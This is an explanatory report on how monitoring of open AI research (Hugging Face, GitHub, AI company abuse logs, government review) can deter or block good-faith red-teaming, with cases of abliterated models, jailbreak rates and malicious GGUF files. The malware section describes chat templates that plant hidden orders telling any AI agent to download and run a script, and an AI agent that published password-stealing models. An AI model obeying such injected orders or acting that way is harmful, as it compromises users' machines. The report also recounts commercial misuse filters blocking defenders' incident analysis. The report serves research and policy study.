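# Monitoring of Open AI Research and Its Effect on Safety Work

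## What is monitored in open AI research, and how could that deter safety work?

Open AI research is research on artificial intelligence done in public or with tools anyone can use. Developers publish models, datasets and code on shared websites, where others download and alter them. Outside researchers also test commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually through ordinary customer accounts. Some people use these same resources to create malware, commit fraud or make sexual images of people without their consent. The websites, AI companies and several governments therefore watch for misuse, and they respond by removing files, closing accounts or threatening legal action. A researcher looking for a flaw in order to get it fixed may type exactly what an attacker types. Measures aimed at attackers can therefore affect the researcher too, or the researcher may abandon the work for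 fear of them.

### The places and the people

A model repository is a site where users publish models, datasets and code. GitHub, which opened in 2008 and has belonged to Microsoft since 2018, began as a host for all kinds of software. Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, became the main site for machine learning in the early 2020s. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied about 2 million models there. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats these sites as a new kind of platform for user-made content, harder to govern than a video site because people can also use a model as a tool.

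Each model on Hugging Face has its own discussion page. In 2022, users and the company's chief executive argued on one such page over GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a hateful message board, before staff blocked access to the model. Users also organized on the chat service Discord to save image models banned from another site by copying them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

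Developers of the best-known commercial models keep them on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. What a model writes for one user is not public, so an outsider who wants to examine it needs an account, which the company can close. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) treats this as a difficulty that social media researchers did not face to the same degree.

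Some safety testers work for the developer or are invited to test, but many others test without permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) was written by 23 people from the second group, most of them at universities, who had tested commercial models and wanted protection for doing so. Its examples include an artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced existing work, and whose account the company repeatedly suspended.

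Much of the work outside testers do is red teaming, which means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its flaws before others exploit them. In computer security, the term implied that the target had authorized the attack. Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders working with or without the developer's consent. These testers often use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. They have used jailbreaks to show, for example, that safeguards had gaps in languages with little training text.

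Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and report flaws and takes care to avoid harming others. The US Department of Justice adopted a similar definition for security research in 2022, and Longpre and colleagues extend it to any model behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. Whether testing qualifies depends on the tester's purpose, the care taken and what happens to the results. A company can learn almost nothing about these from a single prompt, so it has trouble telling good-faith researchers from other users.

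Models that people download are ambiguous in the same way. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. An abliterated model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and "uncensored" is a looser, everyday word for models without such refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies suited to consumer hardware. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

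People close to the field interpret those figures differently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that strips out refusals and says it merely "turns a model into an answering machine." In the same article, the security expert Alan Woodward calls the public supply "a natural magnet for the bad guys." Both can be right, since harmless and malicious users can use the same file.

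### Three watchers and what each can see

Hosting sites can see what users upload, but they learn much less about what happens after a download. Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time the owner saves a change, according to its help page *Malware Scanning*. Users can also report a repository, which opens a public discussion under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The host can therefore examine the file, the description and the account that posted them. 10a Labs, working from outside, also had trouble tracing how models were used. It learned little from the models themselves and found better clues in the code of applications that other people had built on them.

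AI companies see much more, because the model runs on their machines. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where the company judges it necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI also has account details, usage statistics and billing information. Classifiers are programs that sort requests by type, and a misuse filter is an automated system of this kind that flags, blocks or degrades requests that look harmful. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers and adds human review, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which gives no separate figure for researchers.

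How long a company should keep customers' prompts and responses became a point of competition in 2026. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep theirs out of its logs. In August, it acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction alone. Its answer was a system that would give the company a narrow safety signal but no access to the underlying text. Anthropic had required business customers to accept 30 days of retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Monitoring across interactions matters to researchers because it is good at finding patterns like those a red teamer produces by sending two hundred variants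 of one forbidden request.

Governments mostly see the same models, sites and published studies that any member of the public can see. Some years ago NTIA, a telecommunications and technology agency within the US Commerce Department, set out an option under which the government would continuously evaluate powerful open models and build the capacity to respond to dangerous ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a later commentary in Tech Policy Press, called for federal risk review of open-weight models. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running." Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, takes a lighter approach. Its public guide *Hugging Face*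 tells users how the site scans files and what misuse people have reported there. To see a particular person's prompts, a government ordinarily has to ask the company. Anthropic processes such requests from governments and law enforcement agencies, and they can cover the content of conversations.

None of the three can observe an open-weight model running on someone's own machine. Khawam (2026) emphasizes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are public. The host cannot see what happens after the download, and 10a Labs lists private repositories and self-hosted use among the things its census could not capture. This privacy helps both attackers and researchers. Longpre and colleagues say that so much red teaming used Meta's downloadable Llama models partly because nobody could close the tester's account.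 Local testing also lets researchers examine a model's internals more closely than most companies allow. It is a poor substitute for testing a particular commercial product, with its own filters and millions of users, because a flaw in Llama may not exist there.

### From observation to research left undone

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear punishment or are unsure of the rules. Monitoring leads to a chilling effect only if several other things happen in between, and any of them may not happen.

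Monitoring begins when a host scans a file or a company logs a series of prompts. A person, or more often a program, then classifies what was found as misuse or as harmless, and this step can produce errors. When 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models by keyword and by known producer, an AI classifier judged 30 percent of the 17,727 candidates irrelevant, in a single pass that no human checked. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside a model file is not always malicious, so one of the site's malware scanners analyzes the code before raising an alarm. Even when an alarm is correct, the person who made the model may not be an attacker. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a batch of flagged models on Hugging Face that could attack a user's computer. Many of them appeared to come from a South Korean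 research network, which suggests that security researchers had made them.

Classification leads to a sanction if the host or company acts on it, for instance by removing the file, suspending the account or sending a lawyer's letter. A sanction stops one person, and it has a chilling effect if others hear of it and expect the same for themselves. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a type of test, then shape their own work to fit that precedent. A researcher who reads in the terms of service that the company forbids jailbreaking, and may close an account without giving a reason, also has grounds for worry, even if the company has never enforced the rule against anyone like her.

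The last step is that some research does not appear. Abandoning a project is the most obvious form of this, but in informal discussions among Longpre and colleagues and others in their field, people also spoke of delaying studies, choosing milder subjects (such as text when images would have been more revealing), and sharing sensitive results only with a few close contacts. If someone finds a flaw and doesn't disclose it, the flaw remains open to the next person who finds it, who may be less scrupulous.

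Monitoring works against attackers through the same sequence. The company succeeds when a fraudster who expects to lose an account gives up or goes elsewhere, and Longpre and colleagues accept that the terms they criticize serve this purpose. Deterrence becomes a problem when it discourages people whose work would have reduced harm. How often this happens is hard to measure, because studies that were never run can't be counted.

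### Deterrence and blocking

Direct blocking prevents work that researchers are willing to do, so it does not depend on anyone's fears or expectations. A clear case came from Hugging Face in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. The company's defenders wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' misuse filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The defenders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not mean this as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises other defenders to have a capable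 local model ready before an attack.

The defenders were not deterred. When their first attempt failed, they used an open-weight model, which was good enough for the job. If they had needed to test one of the commercial models itself, they would have had no alternative.

Blocking and deterrence need different remedies. A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop its filter from rejecting a tester's requests, and loosening the filter does little for a tester who fears a lawsuit. Blocking is also easier to observe, because companies can count refused requests and researchers can complain about them. Deterrence happens in private, often before a researcher sends the first prompt. An account suspension blocks the person who loses the account and may also deter colleagues who hear about it.

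### One researcher's decision, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a commercial model will help with a certain kind of fraud. To use invented figures, she values the study at $8,000 in publications and reputation. Her other projects depend on the same account, and losing it would cost her $80,000 in wasted work. The study is worth doing only if the chance that it leads to a ban is below 10 percent, because at 10 percent her expected loss equals the study's $8,000 value.

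Suppose the true chance is 2 percent. If she knows this, her expected loss is $1,600 and her gain is $8,000, so she runs the study.

Now suppose she does not know the chance of being suspended. The company publishes no figures on researchers, and she has heard of two suspensions without learning how many people ran similar tests and kept their accounts. She thinks the chance could be 2 percent if the company is lenient or 30 percent if it is strict. With no reason to favor either, she gives them equal weight and arrives at 16 percent. Her expected loss is now $12,800, so she drops the study, even though the company has done nothing to her and very probably would have done nothing.

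If she thought the lenient company three times as likely as the strict one, her estimate of the chance of a ban would fall to 9 percent, and the study would be just worth running despite her uncertainty. Many people in her position would still refuse, because they plan for the bad case when they cannot judge the odds, and in that case her expected loss is $24,000. The size of the loss matters as much as its likelihood. If a quick appeal could restore a wrongly closed account, so that a ban cost her $10,000 instead of $80,000, she would go ahead even with a 30 percent chance of a ban.

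Her calculation also leaves out the benefits to other people. She drops the study even if it would have saved the model's users $200,000 in fraud losses, because none of that money would go to her.

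## What misuse is the monitoring meant to stop?

Monitoring exists to protect people who have no say in what a user asks of a model, such as a woman whose photo someone wants to turn into a nude image, or the customers of a company someone wants to rob. In 2026, outside investigators and AI companies documented sexual images of people who had not consented, help with hacking, malware inside shared models, and fraud and espionage through ordinary accounts. There is good evidence that these misuses happen, but whether monitoring prevents them varies a great deal by type.

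### Sexual images of real people

Besides models, Hugging Face hosts small apps called Spaces, which let visitors run a model in the browser without technical skill. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these apps in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On June 25 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 kinds of task, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. About 3 percent of these contained code to check the finished image, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. In a letter to the company two days after the study came out, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) put the number of apps reviewed at nearly 500.

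To test whether the missing checks matter, Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing apps an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request to make the person topless. Seven complied without a jailbreak. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

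To measure demand, the researchers put their own image-editing apps on the site for a week. The apps recorded what users typed and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73 percent were sexual. Of those, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the user's picture, and 95 percent of these targets were women. About 53 requests concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved celebrities or other recognizable people. The researchers could not tell how many of the other targets were real and how many were AI-generated.

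The 73 percent figure covers only a few apps, not Hugging Face as a whole. People have a reason to try an obscure app if mainstream tools have refused their request, but not if they only want to remove a background. Repeat requests may also have inflated the figure, since users who got the error message could reword their request and send it again. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the figure as a lower bound because they did not advertise the apps as sexual. Even if it is too high, hundreds of such requests reached a handful of unadvertised apps in one week.

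Because the apps had almost no safeguards, the study documents the harm that occurs without monitoring but can't show how much of it monitoring would prevent. According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some app developers but said it was not technically able to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. On August 5, an update to the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether each app will produce such images. The prototype would let the host find dangerous apps without reading every visitor's prompts.

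### Help with hacking

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated," "uncensored" or "heretic." The "heretic" tag is named after Weidmann's software for removing refusals. The count depends on how publishers labeled their models, so it is not comparable with the 10a Labs census, and neither figure measures the number of users or crimes.

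Some publishers say openly what their models are for. One altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is labeled "built for offensive cybersecurity." Its creators claim to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). Hugging Face removed one model with a similar label in October and left others up. The label alone doesn't show that a model is meant for misuse, because security firms also attack systems at the owner's request.

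How much an altered model helps an attacker depends first on what the original can do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the unaltered GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The model wrote working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the count as 50 of 410, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of this ability.

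A success rate of one in eight is more useful than it sounds, because a program can make the attempts unattended and only one has to work. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 72 percent of the time. But the model can probably exploit some flaws easily and others not at all, so repetition would help less. Software makers have usually issued fixes for known flaws like these, so the people most at risk are those who have not installed them.

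Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a reason to stress a rival's dangers. But twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment, which also rated GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models for cyber capability.

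In a separate set of tests, an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, meaning one with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. That is close enough to the original's 64 to 100 percent to weaken the case for policing abliterated copies of this model, because an attacker who loses one can download the official version and use a simple jailbreak. Deleting abliterated copies should matter more when the original model's safeguards are hard to get around.

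Abliterated models also have lawful uses. A team building a scam email filter needs thousands of scam emails to train it, and a model that refuses to write them can't help. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders, and Hugging Face's staff relied on its unaltered predecessor after the July break-in. Abliteration grew out of research into how models work. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the results.

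Woodward, the security expert, acknowledges in the same article that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone copies with the safeguards already removed. Nobody knows how many people who download these copies are defenders. The 10a Labs survey of GitHub leaves this unclear because most of the applications it found were ambiguous.

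### Malware hidden in models

Some shared models are dangerous to the person who downloads them. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were advertised as uncensored or abliterated, so the attackers were exploiting demand for such models.

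The models were in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and usually a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the model's input text. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

Only two of the five files contained malware in the ordinary sense. An account called Mir2k had added a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The trojan sat after the model data, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads. Mir2k first uploaded the files with harmless templates, then days later replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user ran that line, it would unpack and start the trojan. The other three files, from a second account, carried hidden instructions. When a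 user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake order telling any AI agent with access to the computer to download and run a script.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the headline figure of 2,428 counts downloads, not victims, and that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Loading one of the Mir2k files was not enough to start the trojan. KIberblick also notes that Hugging Face's documented virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and model files are often larger. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29.

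Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but Düzgün counted only malicious GGUF models, and attackers have other methods. In May, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In November, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The site had given no warning about one of the fake models.

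In each of these cases, outsiders found the problem and the host then removed the files. This is good evidence for monitoring, and also a reason to be careful about whom it catches. Düzgün had to handle live malware, and the AI Forensics researchers had to ask models for nude images. If a host closed accounts for such conduct without asking about its purpose, it would lose some of the people who report misuse to it.

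### Attackers whom AI companies caught

AI companies can see a whole operation develop inside an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator had AI agents test the group's malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. The operator's methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations, including government ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared its findings with authorities and other companies.

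This came too late for some victims. The operator had already copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Monitoring of this kind limits later losses and helps others recognize the same attacker, but it doesn't protect some of the early victims.

Ordinary fraud can be easier to recognize. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and staff, and prepare daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, meaning the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI banned the accounts. It could not verify how much the scammers had stolen, but it had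 little reason to wonder whether they were researchers, because months of business records can leave little doubt about a user's purpose, even if a single request for a flirtatious message would not reveal it.

### When misuse moves elsewhere

OpenAI also banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own machines. Monitoring the account let OpenAI learn about the campaign and warn others.

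Banned models can move to another site just as easily. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, after pressure from payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Using their list, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again under names such as "LORA" and "Test model." Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, so users looked up a model's old name on a separate website, which linked to the new copy.

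About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on this one site. The true share may be higher, since the reporter could find only copies that the separate website listed. Civitai's ban probably reduced casual use, because people now had to know about that website to find a model. It did much less to stop the organized group that had saved the files in advance. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the sexual deepfake models that reporters flagged, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

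One of the five November malware files also stayed online after its removal from Hugging Face. KIberblick found it on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it was still available on November 29 with 173 downloads. The two copies had the same hash, a digital fingerprint that identical files share. Sites that exchanged lists of hashes could block exact copies of known malware or banned models, though changing even one byte of a file would give it a new hash.

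### Uses that nobody can watch

Criminals used to buy jailbreaks, stolen access keys or models built for crime from one another. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon says they can now download GLM-5.2 and run it out of sight on their own machines to write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

Some terrorism researchers regard this as the most serious gap. They argue that an abliterated model on private hardware would suit a terrorist well because it is cheap, hard to detect, and impossible to recall after its release. Skeptics answer that terrorists have usually preferred simple, available tools to advanced ones. The researchers agree, but say a downloadable model is now such a tool. Another objection is that dangerous information is already online. The researchers respond that a model can also correct a person's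 mistakes and encourage someone who is hesitating.

This is a strong argument about opportunity, but it supports monitoring only weakly, because monitoring can at most make such a file harder to find. The argument applies more directly to what developers do before release, such as testing whether others can easily remove a model's safeguards.

Controls on commercial models can still give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most capable commercial models released four months earlier. While Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the organizations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each one the software's owners fixed left fewer for users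 of the next open-weight model to exploit.

It is unclear how much damage open-weight models have done so far. In an article that Blanco summarizes, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by October 6, more than a month after Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. Axios reported in June that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was poorly made. Both observations count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators of a break-in may be unable to tell which model, if any, wrote the code.

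## How do model repositories and forums decide what to remove?

Model repositories rely heavily on user complaints, and their written rules give staff wide discretion over how to respond. GitHub expressly permits security research that attackers could also use. Hugging Face's clause on malicious code has no such exception, yet the site leaves up thousands of models that the clause might cover. Staff there usually enforce the clause less strictly than its wording allows, but researchers can't easily predict when they will apply it.

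### One upload on Hugging Face

Suppose a researcher removes the refusals from an open-weight model to learn how little effort this takes, then uploads the abliterated copy so that others can check her results. According to eSafety, visitors to Hugging Face can see results from one of its malware scanners, made by the security company Protect AI, before they download anything. Her files pass the scan because they contain no malware, even though the model would write malware if asked.

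Anyone who objects to the model can then report it from its page, choosing "ethical issue," "legal issue," "not working" or "other" and adding an explanation. According to Hugging Face, a report about a comment goes to the moderation team, while a report about a model is followed by a public discussion. The researcher can respond there and other users can defend her, but everyone can also read the accusation before staff have judged it. Reports are also subject to the site's content policy, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, so an abusive report may itself break the rules.

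Hugging Face has said that when it judges a model, it considers the model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. These criteria don't settle the researcher's case, because her model is based on a reputable one and she has documented it carefully, but nobody knows what the people who downloaded it are doing with it.

The company promises immediate action against what it calls restricted content, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. This includes "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code." The clause contains no exception for research or teaching. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026.

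Whether the researcher has broken the rule depends on the words "designed" and "attempts." Her model would write malware if someone asked, but she designed it to test safeguards. A colleague who uploads a model containing malicious code to prove that the scanners miss it has a weaker case, because the file does transmit that code. The flagged models that seemed to come from a South Korean research network may have been demonstrations of this kind.

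If staff decide against her, they can take the model out of the rankings, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict interactions, disable access or ask her to change it instead of deleting it, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. They can also suspend or close her account. She could try to avoid a removal by gating the model, which means requiring visitors to accept conditions and share their contact details before they download it. The site did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale studied it, and they thought the requirement might amount to "friction theatre."

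Losing the account would be much worse for her than losing one file, because she would also lose her other models, datasets and apps, and links to them in other people's papers might stop working. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content at its sole discretion and to close an account without cause or notice. She can send a complaint with her evidence, which the company promises to review and answer, but it sets no deadline. According to ConductAtlas, she can also take the dispute to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company.

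### GitHub's exception for security research

GitHub wrote its exception after a public dispute over code it had removed. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that Chinese hackers were exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and urged customers to install the fixes. About a week later Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. By then hackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed Jang's code within hours, saying that attackers were actively exploiting one of the flaws.

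Security researchers often publish such code once a fix exists, and they disagreed about whether Jang should have waited. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can push organizations to install a fix. Other analysts replied that some small organizations can't install fixes quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary proposed that researchers study an exploit privately and publish advice on defending against it, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*.

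Much of the anger concerned Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Some researchers said that GitHub removed only exploits that embarrassed Microsoft and tolerated those for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, replied that he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' products too, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Reutemann (2021), in *Critics fume after Github removes exploit code for Exchange vulnerabilities*, cited an Ars Technica report that some critics had pledged to take large bodies of their work off GitHub. Jang, whose code GitHub had removed, told VICE that the removal was "ok" and that he had wanted to warn people to fix their servers.

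In late April, GitHub published draft rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) and invited comments until June 1. The draft would have let GitHub remove malware that supported ongoing attacks. Many researchers saw this as a tightening of the rules, according to SC Media's *Researchers sound the alarm after GitHub floats stricter policies*. The final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), expressly permits dual-use security research, which can serve both defense and attack. GitHub also promised to assume good intentions and added a right of appeal to the policy. It acknowledged that readers could have taken its earlier, broader language as hostile to such projects.

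GitHub kept a narrower power to restrict dual-use projects, which it may use in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver the code to victims. It usually puts the project behind a login, for a limited time where feasible, and tells the owner where possible. It recommends, but does not require, that researchers clearly label harmful material and give a contact address. The allowance for dual-use projects does not extend to npm, a registry from which developers' programs install code, because GitHub does not regard npm as a place for research.

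Jang's code would have a better chance of staying up under these rules. GitHub removed it because attackers were exploiting the flaw, not because they were fetching the code from GitHub. If they had been, GitHub could still have removed it, because Jang had posted it as a gist, a quick way to share a snippet. GitHub can't put a gist behind a login, and its policy gives this as an example of when it may remove content entirely.

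GitHub bans tools for making synthetic text, images or video if they are designed for, or in any way encourage, the creation of sexual images of people without their consent, child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda. To decide, GitHub looks at how the developers have configured and marketed the tool, what they write in the documentation, which sites they link to and what help they give users. It can therefore remove one program and keep another with much the same abilities.

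Two older cases show how much a program's presentation can matter. In 2018, GitHub apparently required a login to download a program that swapped faces in videos, and lifted the restriction the next year. The program's developers had written that it was not for "inappropriate content." In 2019, GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, an app built to undress photographs of women. Enforcement still fell well short of the rule, as Gorwa and Veale found several imitations of DeepNude on the site in 2023.

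Judging a project in context helps researchers, who can explain in the documentation what their tool is for, but anyone can write a disclaimer. Some contributors to the face-swapping program used anonymous second accounts, even though a popular project would normally have improved their reputations. Gorwa and Veale conclude that these contributors knew how people would misuse the program. Developers find it harder to disguise the help they give users, and a disclaimer means little if they show someone how to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph.

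GitHub has also reversed a removal after taking legal advice. In October 2020, the US recording industry's trade association demanded that it take down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. The association cited Section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. GitHub complied, but after a public outcry it concluded that the program did not bypass any such lock and restored it. It then set up a $1 million defense fund for developers in the same position. By September 2023, GitHub had offered more than forty project owners help finding legal resources, according to Gorwa and Veale. Some may have declined, because an owner who formally contests a copyright notice has to give up anonymity and may be sued.

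### Why models are hard to judge

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is content as well as a tool, because people can extract stored material from it. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data. If anyone can easily extract an illegal text from a model, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed file containing the same text.

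Models can also produce material that was never in their training data, such as a real person's voice singing a new song. The host can't find that song by searching the files, because it doesn't exist until a user asks for it. Users can apply a model to tasks its maker never considered and connect it to other software that spreads the results automatically.

A host could judge a tool by what its maker intended, by what people have actually done with it, or by what they could do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. A host that judged by intent would keep the abliterated model from the earlier example, because its maker wanted to study safeguards. A host that judged by known misuse would also keep it until someone traced a crime to it, which is difficult once people run the model privately. A host that judged by possible misuse would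 have to remove it, along with many ordinary models that people can misuse in the same ways after a simple jailbreak.

Intent is the easiest to judge because staff can start with the title and description, while the other tests require them to follow what happens elsewhere or predict it. Hosts therefore have a practical reason to rely on intent, even though uploaders can lie. Hugging Face does apply a test of possible misuse in one narrow area. A clause that ConductAtlas lists as applying to Australian users requires them to take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

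Since Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023 and 2024, testing what a model can do has become easier for some harms. For example, AI Forensics' prototype can automatically check whether an image app will undress a person. Almost any app that does this to a stranger's photograph is dangerous, so a host can act on the result without knowing what the developer intended. Tests of hacking ability are less useful to a moderator, because defenders also want models that can find and exploit flaws.

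### Three removals on Hugging Face

In June 2022, before Hugging Face had a content policy, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a hateful message board. He had let the model post more than 30,000 messages on the board. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but was willing to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that made it easy to try. Staff later blocked all access, explaining on the model's page that they had found no way to make sure others would use it only for research.

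Hugging Face's terms already let it remove anything that concerned it, so it did not need a policy to act. But a researcher reading those terms beforehand could not have guessed that a model of hateful speech, which might help train a program to detect such speech, would be unacceptable. Kilcher did at least get a hearing, and other researchers could follow the reasoning. The company published a policy two months later but left the rules for models and datasets open for public discussion. Those rules came in June 2023, when it rewrote the policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes the new version as centered on consent, with staff intervening in disputes between users "only when necessary."

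Hugging Face also removed models that let users generate songs in an imitation of the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. It cited the license of the voice software behind one of them, in which the developers forbade political and religious uses. Hugging Face published one partly redacted removal request, dated August 2023. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the software's owner, a government or somebody else sent it, and they found no published request for the other model they examined.

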